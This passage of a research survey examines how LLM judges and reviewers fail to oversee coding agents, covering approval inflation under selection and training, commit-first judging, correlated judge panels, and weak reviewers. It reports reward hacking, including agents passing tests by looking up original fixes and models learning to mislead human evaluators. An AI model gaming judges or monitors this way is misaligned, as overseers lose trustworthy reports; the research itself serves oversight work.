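If a judge accepts 5% of wrong programs and its errors are independent, it has a 56% chance of accepting at least one of 16 wrong programs. For a judge that accepts 1%, the chance is still 15%. An error rate that looks excellent for single programs can therefore be far too high when an agent keeps trying until the judge accepts one.

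Selection still helps when the judge is good enough and some of the attempts are correct, as the results with SWE-RM showed. In Zhou's experiment, using a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap to 38 points on the same 16 programs per problem. The wording of the prompt mattered even more for Llama 3.1 8B. With a strict prompt, it approved too few of the chosen programs, and the gap was −11 points. With a lenient prompt, the gap was 72 points on the same programs.

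These are all small models, but stronger ones can have the same problem. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python functions for four small tasks, in twelve rounds of eight functions. Half of each function's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the function using the documented set-up of DeepEval, a widely used evaluation tool. The two best functions in each round became the starting point for the next.

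One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). In two separate runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 functions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The winning function contained this condition:

```
current_start <= last_end + 1
```

The function also merges (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge identified what the line did but gave the function a perfect score because it "correctly handles touching intervals". The visible tests couldn't catch the error because none of them included two intervals with a gap of one.

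Both models probably tended to misinterpret the task in the same way, and selection never removed the resulting fault because the score did not penalise it. The fault was common from the first round, so the search did not gradually discover a weakness in the judge. On two of the other tasks, Sonnet wrote correct functions from the start and no gap appeared.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Zhou studied training with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. Qwen3-4B played both roles in this loop:

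1. As the author, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. It had to give a short answer in a fixed format, without reasoning at length first.
2. As the judge, it accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the right one.
3. For problems where it had accepted one answer and rejected another, training made the accepted kind more likely and the rejected kind less likely.
4. The loop then ran once more.

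On 1,319 separate test problems, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 91%.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so the judge might have become more lenient during training. Zhou ruled this out by giving the trained model's wrong answers to the original, untrained judge. On a subset of 128 problems, that judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after it. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

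In a control run, Zhou used the same training method and data but rewarded answers that matched the correct ones. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from this kind of training in general.

When Zhou repeated the experiment using Gemma 3 12B to both write and judge the code, approval rose in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, neither approval nor the false acceptance rate rose.

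The ban on long reasoning also matters a great deal. It kept accuracy low, which left the author many wrong answers to make more convincing. The table compares the results with those from a run that allowed reasoning, on a related set of problems:

| Author and judge | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
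| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |

With reasoning allowed, the gap was small, but the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. That figure comes from a single run.

Zhou did no such training on code. The code experiments were more realistic because they allowed normal reasoning, but they covered only selection. They are good evidence that a weak judge's approval can rise without the code getting better. We don't yet know whether training a modern coding agent on a modern judge's verdicts would have as large an effect as in the mathematics runs.

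### The same effect on human evaluators

Human evaluators had the same problem before model judges became common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward meant to predict human ratings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs for APPS problems. In a pilot study, people had checked such programs with two or three simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

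Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although those programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

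The students spent slightly more time on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the new programs that were wrong often passed every test the students thought of. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full test suite, compared with 58% for the original model's program, yet the students' tests revealed errors only in the original model's program.

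Wen and colleagues also trained a version on the full test suites. Its programs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The imperfect reward had caused the problem, as in Zhou's control run.

An earlier method uses a model's internal activity to detect when it is writing flawed code. It worked almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.3%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code. It did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained without asking for misleading programs. A method that detects deliberate deception may therefore miss persuasive mistakes that nobody intended.

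### Panels of judges

One defence is to ask several different models and accept an answer only if all of them do. Zhou tried this on the mathematics answers with judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In one run, the panel after training accepted 55% of the wrong answers and about 64% of the correct ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Over three runs, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average.

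The code-writing model had never been trained against the Llama and Gemma judges, but they too came to accept more of its wrong answers. Gemma's false acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%, and Llama's from 48% to 57%. Even if the three judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers in that run.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen model that played no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

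The panel did better on code, where the programs had not been through training or selection. Three judges that individually accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong programs unanimously accepted 16%. That is lower than the best judge's 26%, but if the judges' errors had been independent, they would have unanimously accepted only 7%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns this kind of overlap into a number of effective votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, then

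effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

On one set of questions, the correlation r between nine models from seven families was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

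In Kohli's experiments, the best single judge roughly matched the panel's majority vote on one set of questions and beat it on two others. But someone without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel can still help protect against picking a poor one.

The questions were about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answers were the majority views of 100 people, so the exact numbers may not carry over to code. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern elsewhere: ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Training a second copy of the same judge from a different random starting point did not help much. The errors of two such copies had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

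### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each mathematics problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if it was unsure. The judge could see the author's answer while solving the problem, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then tried a method known as commit-first judging, which required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the author's, and to accept only if the two numbers matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the author's answer. When Zhou hid the author's answer until the judge had solved the problem, the result was about the same, and the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers.

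A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore has a limit:

FAR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems.

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so if it had worked independently, its false acceptance rate would have been at most about 7%. The judge that had only been told to solve the problem had a rate of 72%, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its own.

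The method also worked as a training reward. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the author's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. This prevented the inflation, but the author's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

The experiment favoured this remedy in two ways. First, the model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 21% as an author, because as an author it couldn't reason at length. A judge will rarely be so much better than the agent it checks. Second, in the runs with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. Some of the improvement there may come from the higher limit.

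### Committing to a program

In mathematics, the judge only has to check whether two numbers are equal. Two correct programs can look completely different, so it is less clear what a judge of code should commit to or what counts as a match.

Zhou had the judge sketch its own algorithm before scoring the program. In another version, the judge wrote a complete, runnable program instead. In both versions the judge still assessed the submitted program's correctness by reading it, so the limit on false acceptance no longer strictly applies. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, when choosing among 16 programs.

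| Judge | Ordinary verdict | Sketches an algorithm first | Writes a complete program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 23 | 20 |

Committing first helped the 8B judge but still left a large gap of 23 points. It made the smallest judge slightly worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

If the judge's side can run code, it can run the judge's program and the submitted one on the same inputs and compare their behaviour instead of their text. The judge's program then serves as a reference solution that nobody has checked. This comparison would wrongly reject some correct programs when the specification allows several outputs, as in the example of removing duplicates from a list.

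The judge could also commit to tests by writing inputs and expected outputs before it reads the program. Zhou leaves this to future work, but *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some reason to think it could work. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote tests that served as the reward for training a larger coding model. The coding model improved about as much as it did with a reward based on the true labels.

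Gozel tested commit-first judging on the Python tasks with Opus 4.8. The judge wrote one solution per task before scoring began, and then compared every function with it. This table shows how many of the 96 functions in each of two runs got a high score but failed the hidden tests:

| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merge intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

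For the durations task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input it should have rejected. Functions with the same fault matched it and got high scores. In one run, the final functions did exactly as well on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

The perfect result on the intervals task may be partly luck. When Gozel separately asked Opus to solve that task three times, it succeeded only once, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times. Haiku was also much harder to mislead as an ordinary judge. Only 4 of the 96 functions got a high score from it and failed the tests. On this task, the ability to solve the problem mattered more than the model's general strength.

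Gozel recommends checking in advance whether a judge can solve the tasks it will judge, which cost only pennies here. But checking the judge's solutions requires trusted tests, which are missing when there is no answer key. A team could use similar tasks that do have tests, though the contrast between the two tasks in the table shows that success on one task may not carry over to another.

The study has only four small tasks and a few runs, and its author is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. It also covers 24 judge set-ups that come with popular evaluation tools. Committing first would make sense for all of them, but none require it. Nine have the judge work through the problem step by step with the submitted answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's experiment.

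### Judges that worked as rewards

Training on a judge's scores has sometimes worked well. Zeng and colleagues got almost the same results with Dockerless as the reward as with real tests, and Shum and colleagues found SWE-RM's scores about as useful as tests on several benchmarks. Both judges were trained on the test results of many earlier patches, whereas Zhou used general-purpose models as judges. Dockerless was also given the official fix. These differences probably explain much of the contrast with Zhou's results.

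The two sets of results are also compatible because a higher share of solved tasks is good evidence that the agent learned something useful from the reward, but it doesn't show whether the patches that still failed had become harder to recognise as failures.

Even a judge that has the right answer can be fooled. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge had the true answer to each mathematics problem, and its scores served as the reward. The scores rose sharply during training, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early. Changing the training method to favour more stable solutions reduced the problem, and a weaker judge with this change produced the same result as a stronger judge without it.

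Checking what code does when it runs seems to help more. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to build web pages, using judges that read the code and looked at screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. Another judge scored what happened in recordings of the page in use. To make the recordings, a model planned actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carried them out in a real browser. With this judge as the reward, the code stayed about the same length and the models did better on test tasks.

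Models rewarded for passing tests can also learn to take shortcuts. When the Qwen Team trained a model on repository tasks with tests, it learned to pass some of them by looking up the original fix. On average across three benchmarks, 29% of its attempts passed the tests using such shortcuts. This fell to 0.6% after the researchers added a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour during training. But they used the same monitor to count the shortcuts, so the 0.6% may leave out any that the model learned to take without triggering it.

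The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that developers have to keep updating their judges and tests. In these experiments, the team regularly reviewed the model's recent attempts for new shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor's list.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

Besides improving the judge, researchers have tried training the model that writes the answers to produce ones a judge can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct.

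The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so that it learned to catch mistakes that earlier verifiers had missed.

Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler. People who had only 45 seconds to check a solution became better at judging the helpful ones. A comparison prover rewarded only for correct answers was the most accurate, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people judged them less reliably. The helpful prover became more accurate than it was at the start but less accurate than the comparison prover, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

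The method needs known answers for training because the reward depends on whether each solution is really correct. When the verifier was as large as the prover, later rounds no longer made the verifier more robust, and when the verifier was extremely small, training became unstable.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem and does not change during training, while the other learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. In the experiments, the solutions became easier to follow and the system's accuracy did not suffer, though the researchers have yet to measure the improvement with human readers. For code, the second model would also have to preserve the program's behaviour exactly, or the judge would be checking a different program from the one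 that runs.

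## Checking a stronger coding agent with a weaker reviewer

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. A team that uses someone else's coding agent can't train it this way. The team can only choose a reviewer and decide what the reviewer sees. That reviewer may well be weaker than the agent, because a weaker model is cheaper or because the agent is already the strongest model available. Can a weaker reviewer still tell correct patches from defective ones, and what does it need to do so?

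Checking code can be easier than writing it, since one input with a wrong output is enough to reject a program. But stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), models rejected fewer of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Weaker models more often made surface errors, such as self-contradictions.

### A guard that lets the number 1 through

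Guo and colleagues collected 411 attempts by three coding agents at tasks from existing projects, and labelled each by running the official tests. Their main set has 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, of which 101 were defective. Of these, 76 left out something the task required, nine broke something that used to work, and 16 contained no code changes. A second set has 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 198 attempts were correct or empty, so they can't show whether a reviewer finds real defects.

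The six reviewers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. "Weak" here means older or smaller than GPT-5.4, since Guo and colleagues did not measure the reviewers' ability. Each reviewer voted five times on every attempt, and the majority decided between "accept", "reject" and "uncertain".

One task concerned Django's `isnull` option, which lets a programmer search a database for records where a field is empty (`True`) or filled in (`False`). The issue asked Django to refuse any other value. GPT-5.4 added this guard, where `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied:

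```
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the guard lets the number 1 through. The patch otherwise looks careful, because it changes the right place and includes a new test. That test tries the value 1 and would have exposed the fault, but the agent never got it to run. The agent submitted the patch anyway, and it failed the official test.

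Llama 3.1 8B accepted this patch by five votes to none when it saw only the issue and the changed lines. It unanimously rejected the patch when it also saw automatically compiled notes, including a warning that the comparison "can be surprising for 0/1". This correct rejection is weak evidence that the notes helped, because with notes of this kind the same reviewer also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches in the main set.

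### Unchecked notes and official test results

The notes organise the changed code, compare it with the requirements and add warnings, such as that the patch edits test files. No separate check has confirmed anything in them. Grounded evidence, by contrast, comes from a check the reviewer's side ran itself, such as a test run.

Without either, the reviewers missed most omissions. On a set of 32 Django attempts that Guo and colleagues used to design their method, Llama accepted all nine incomplete patches after reading only the changes, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. Even with the full record of the agent's work, Qwen 2.5 32B caught only 17% of the omissions.

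Of the remaining 122 attempts by GPT-5.4, 90 were defective. The table shows what happened on all 122, first with the notes and then with the official test results.

| Reviewer | Notes: defective patches rejected | Notes: good patches rejected | Official results: defective patches rejected | Official results: good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
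| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the notes, every reviewer rejected good patches about as often as defective ones, and two rejected the good ones slightly more often. The reviewers differed mainly in how often they rejected patches overall. GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the good ones with the notes, but made no errors with the official results.

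The labels come from the same official tests, so a reviewer only had to find the line that reported whether those tests had passed. Since there are no official tests in real use, the result is only an upper limit on what a weak reviewer could do.

Some reviewers did even worse. Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected 47% of the good patches. The researchers examined 198 of its wrongful rejections from a later run and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. Typically, the model claimed that the tests had failed while quoting a line that showed they had passed. The researchers therefore recommend that a program act directly on a clear test result, without asking a small model to interpret it.

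Another experiment suggests that the reviewers lacked precise, accurate claims about what was missing from the code. The researchers deleted one branch of the logic from each of 15 correct patches. Llama caught one of these omissions with ordinary notes and all 15 when the notes identified the missing piece. The researchers could supply that information only because they had deleted the code themselves.

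### A sequence of checks without official tests

Guo and colleagues then built a system that uses only what a team would have in practice. It stops at the first step that gives a verdict:

1. If the patch contains no code changes, reject it.
2. Look for errors that a program can find without running the code, such as a name that is never defined. Reject the patch if it caused such an error. Errors that were already in the project don't count. Without this condition, the step would have rejected two correct patches in the design set.
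3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch, and run the test on the old code first. Keep it only if it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code, accept the patch if the test passes, and reject it if the test fails.
4. If there is still no verdict, show the patch and the evidence so far to Llama 3.1 8B, which may answer "uncertain".

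The fail-first rule in step 3 removes tests that would pass whatever the patch did, and tests that fail on the old code for an irrelevant reason, such as a missing library. The test of Django's file permissions described near the start came from this step.

The system is only partly a weak reviewer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the tests. For the 59 Gemini attempts, it also wrote the patches. Seeing the patch could have led the test writer to copy the patch's mistakes, as happened in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments. Guo and colleagues looked for tests that passed on the agent's patch but failed on the official fix and found none in the design set. Tests written without the patch did worse.

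After settling on a design, they ran the system once on 121 of the 122 GPT-5.4 attempts, because they had lost access to one file. It rejected 76% of the defective patches and 66% of the good ones. On the Gemini attempts, it rejected 80% of the defective patches and 67% of the good ones. It gave a verdict on almost nine in ten attempts, but a third of its verdicts on GPT-5.4's work were wrong.

The first three steps decided only 36 of the 121 attempts. The system had no decisive check for the other 85, so they went to the small model, Llama, which again had to judge from unconfirmed evidence. Llama made 19 of the system's 21 false rejections.

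Giving a somewhat stronger reviewer its own tools helped a little. GPT-4.1, able to search the code and run commands, reviewed 40 of the GPT-5.4 attempts. It gave verdicts on 55% of them, and 36% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 46% for the sequence of checks on the same 40 attempts. But GPT-4.1 read far more text and averaged less than one command per attempt, so this is a poor test of what a more active reviewer could do.

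### What this means for 100 patches

Defective patches made up about three quarters of the 121 attempts, which is far more than a team using a good agent would expect. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 patches are defective. The base-rate method used earlier for short programs, applied to the published rates, gives this:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 defective patches | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
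| 90 good patches | 59 | 11 | 20 |

The system rejects about 67 patches, of which 59 (89%) are good and about 8 are defective. Rejecting 67 patches at random would catch 6.7 defective ones on average, so the system catches only about one more than chance.

The system's approval is no better. It accepts about 13 patches, of which 1.7 (13%) are defective, compared with 10% of the patches it started with. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the rates imply that the system accepted only four good patches in the whole experiment. Still, these figures give no reason to think a team could merge the accepted patches without checking them.

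The calculation assumes that the error rates would stay the same if fewer patches were defective. Guo and colleagues describe the system as a stress test and do not claim that it is ready for use.

### Failed tests and passed tests

In step 3, 82% of the patches that failed a generated test were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. If the test itself is right, a failure proves that the patch is defective, but a patch can pass and still have defects that the test doesn't check for.

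The `isnull` guard illustrates this. Suppose a generated test supplies the text "yes" and expects an error. The old code raises no error, so the test fails, as the fail-first rule requires. In the patched code, the guard raises an error because "yes" is neither `True` nor `False`, so the test passes. Step 3 would accept the patch, even though the guard still lets the number 1 through.

A failing test can also mislead. For another Django issue, the generated test failed on both the agent's patch and the official fix because it required more than the issue did. The fail-first rule can't remove such a test, since the code from before the fix doesn't meet the extra requirement either.

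As with comments in the code, how strongly a failed test points to a defect depends on how much more often defective patches fail than correct ones. The 82% looks high partly because about 70% of the patches, excluding empty submissions, were defective to begin with. If the patches that reached a usable test had the same mix, a failure raised the chance of a defect from 70% to 82%, and a pass left the chance that the patch was correct at about 30%. If only 10% of patches were defective, a failure on the same tests would raise the chance of a defect to about 18%.

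These figures are rough because the tests could have decided the outcome for only about 21 patches. They still support the researchers' view that a failing test can be grounds for rejecting a patch, but one passing test can't establish that the patch is correct. A failure also gives someone a specific input and expected output to check against the issue, which takes less work than reviewing the whole patch.

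### Code that is easier to review

A team can make the agent write code that is easier to check, instead of looking for better checks after the agent has finished. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) tested this on two versions of a Python program of about 500 lines that evaluates language models. Both versions behaved the same way. One was ordinary Python, and the other followed strict rules, enforced by software, about what type of value each function may receive and return. The stricter version also stated the program's other rules next to the code they applied to.

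Claude Opus 4.6 inserted 11 flaws that Winninger had designed as backdoors, and the program's tests detected none of them. One was in a function that should produce one result per category of question. The flawed function started a new result whenever the category changed from one question to the next, so questions in the order mathematics, history, mathematics would give three results instead of two. The tests missed this because their questions were already sorted by category. In the strict version, the text above the function stated that questions may come in any order and that each category gets exactly one result. A reviewer could see that the code contradicted this text without knowing anything else about the program.

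The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. It read one function at a time and answered a separate question in each pass, such as whether the function's behavior matched its description. In some conditions it also received descriptions of the other parts of the program that the function used, extracted by a 200-line documentation tool.

| Version of the program | Documentation tool | Flaws found | Share of findings that were right |
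|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 100% |
| Ordinary | yes | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 100% |
| Strict | no | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 88.9% |
| Strict | yes | 10 of 11 (90.9%) | 95.7% |

The gain depended on how many passes the reviewer made. In an earlier trial with eight flaws, Gemma reviewed each function in a single pass. It found five of the flaws in the ordinary version without the tool, but only four in the strict version with it. Gemma tended to stop at the first striking problem, and the extra text made this worse. With several passes, it found seven of the same eight flaws in the strict version.

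Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and a single flaw changes the result by nine percentage points. How much the strict style contributed is also unclear. The reviewer of the strict version always saw the rules that the flaws broke, but Winninger's two descriptions of the set-up are inconsistent about whether the reviewer of the ordinary version did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the reviewer a better specification, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that Llama caught omissions once told what to look for.

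### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

A reviewer can be accurate in general and still miss the particular mistakes its agent makes. The share of patches that are defective and get through is

P(agent is wrong) × P(reviewer accepts | agent is wrong).

Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of tasks, and a reviewer accepts 20% of wrong patches by other authors. If the reviewer accepted this agent's wrong patches at the same rate, 2% of the agent's patches would be wrong but accepted. If the reviewer usually shared the agent's misunderstanding and accepted 80% of its wrong patches, 8% would be wrong but accepted, and review would catch only a fifth of the wrong patches.

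Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It builds on an older formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and the probability each assigns to it.

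They then had nine models judge other models' answers to exam-style questions without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. A reviewer that is a different model from the one that wrote the code is therefore not enough if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

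In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. If that continues, finding an independent reviewer for a strong agent will get harder. But the comparison used multiple-choice questions, and all the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gives more recent evidence of shared mistakes in code. It repeats a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and found that their programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents from several providers wrote the program in Python, Rust or Pascal. Forty-eight of the programs passed an initial set of 200 tests, and the researchers ran each of these on a million random inputs.

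Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The main cause was a geometry problem that involved deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

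Changing the agent did not reliably avoid the shared faults. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents (55%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%). Majority votes among three different programs still failed about a third as often, on average, as single programs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 contest-style problems with twelve mostly smaller or older models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when one model had written all five. Failures coincided most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, where a second check is most needed.

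Both experiments compared code authors with each other, so neither directly measured whether reviewers miss errors they would make themselves. A reviewer that would compute the wrong circle will probably approve a program that does so. The panels that came to accept the same wrong answers after training also suggest this.

### Reviewers from another provider

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 errors were planted in them. In the first run, a fresh session of the same Claude model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The two models together found 85 errors (57%), while two Claude reviews together found 64 (43%).

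A review by a second model therefore added more than a second review by Claude, which had produced the work. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer, whether or not it missed different errors than Claude did. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better overall than Claude did on its own work, and Claude scored highest on the code alone. An automatic procedure matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

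A weak reviewer can also make the code worse if it is allowed to change it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
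|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude was the stronger author on these problems. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three of the ten wrong ones and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones. In one case it replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed the hidden tests. GPT-5.5 comes from a different company than Claude, but that did not make up for its being weaker on these problems. A reviewer that could only object, and had to name an input on which the program fails, would have had fewer chances to break correct programs, though Xiang and colleagues did not test one.

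Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, ran a small pilot in a more realistic setting. Claude and Codex each answered ten questions about a real codebase and reviewed the other's answers. Codex raised an important problem with six of Claude's answers, and Claude did so with two of Codex's. Another Claude model decided which problems were important. No model reviewed answers from its own provider, so the pilot can't show whether using a different provider helped.

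Its most useful finding is that the software around the reviewer can accept verdicts from reviews that went wrong. In simulated reviews, an earlier version of that software recorded a clean verdict as a completed review even when only 1% of the text had reached the reviewer. Xu and Chen fixed this, but after they began collecting data for a larger study, they discovered that the software also accepted verdicts from reviewer programs that had ended with an error. They hadn't recorded how each program ended and couldn't tell which of their first 25 observations were affected, so they set all 25 aside and started again.

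## The argument for model judges as oversight of coding agents

Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to keep human supervision effective as AI output grows in volume and difficulty. The argument for using model judges this way with coding agents has six premises:

1. People cannot read all the code that agents write.
2. Checking a change costs less than writing it.
3. A judge's verdicts track whether the code is correct.
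4. The verdicts still track correctness when the author adapts to the judge.
5. The reviewer and the author do not make the same errors.
6. Someone acts on what the reviewer finds.

If all six are true, people can supervise far more code than they can read, because a model reads it for them and they deal with what it reports.

Model judges' verdicts match actual correctness well on short programs with ordinary faults, but much less well on faults that the available tests miss and on changes to whole repositories. When a judge's approval decides which code an agent keeps or learns from, the approval rate can rise without the code getting better. Models from different companies often fail on the same inputs, so using a second model removes only some of the shared errors.

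### More code than people read

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that its code output per engineer tripled in a year. Before it introduced a model reviewer, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments. Some of the others may have needed none, but Anthropic's customers also report that reviewers skim many pull requests instead of reading them carefully.

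Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Changes were more often too large according to 60%, and less often according to 13%. Their own reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted according to 47%, and less often according to 19%. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of the people invited took part, so developers with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

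Public records show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. But that gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from the most automated contributors, called "fleet operators" in the study.

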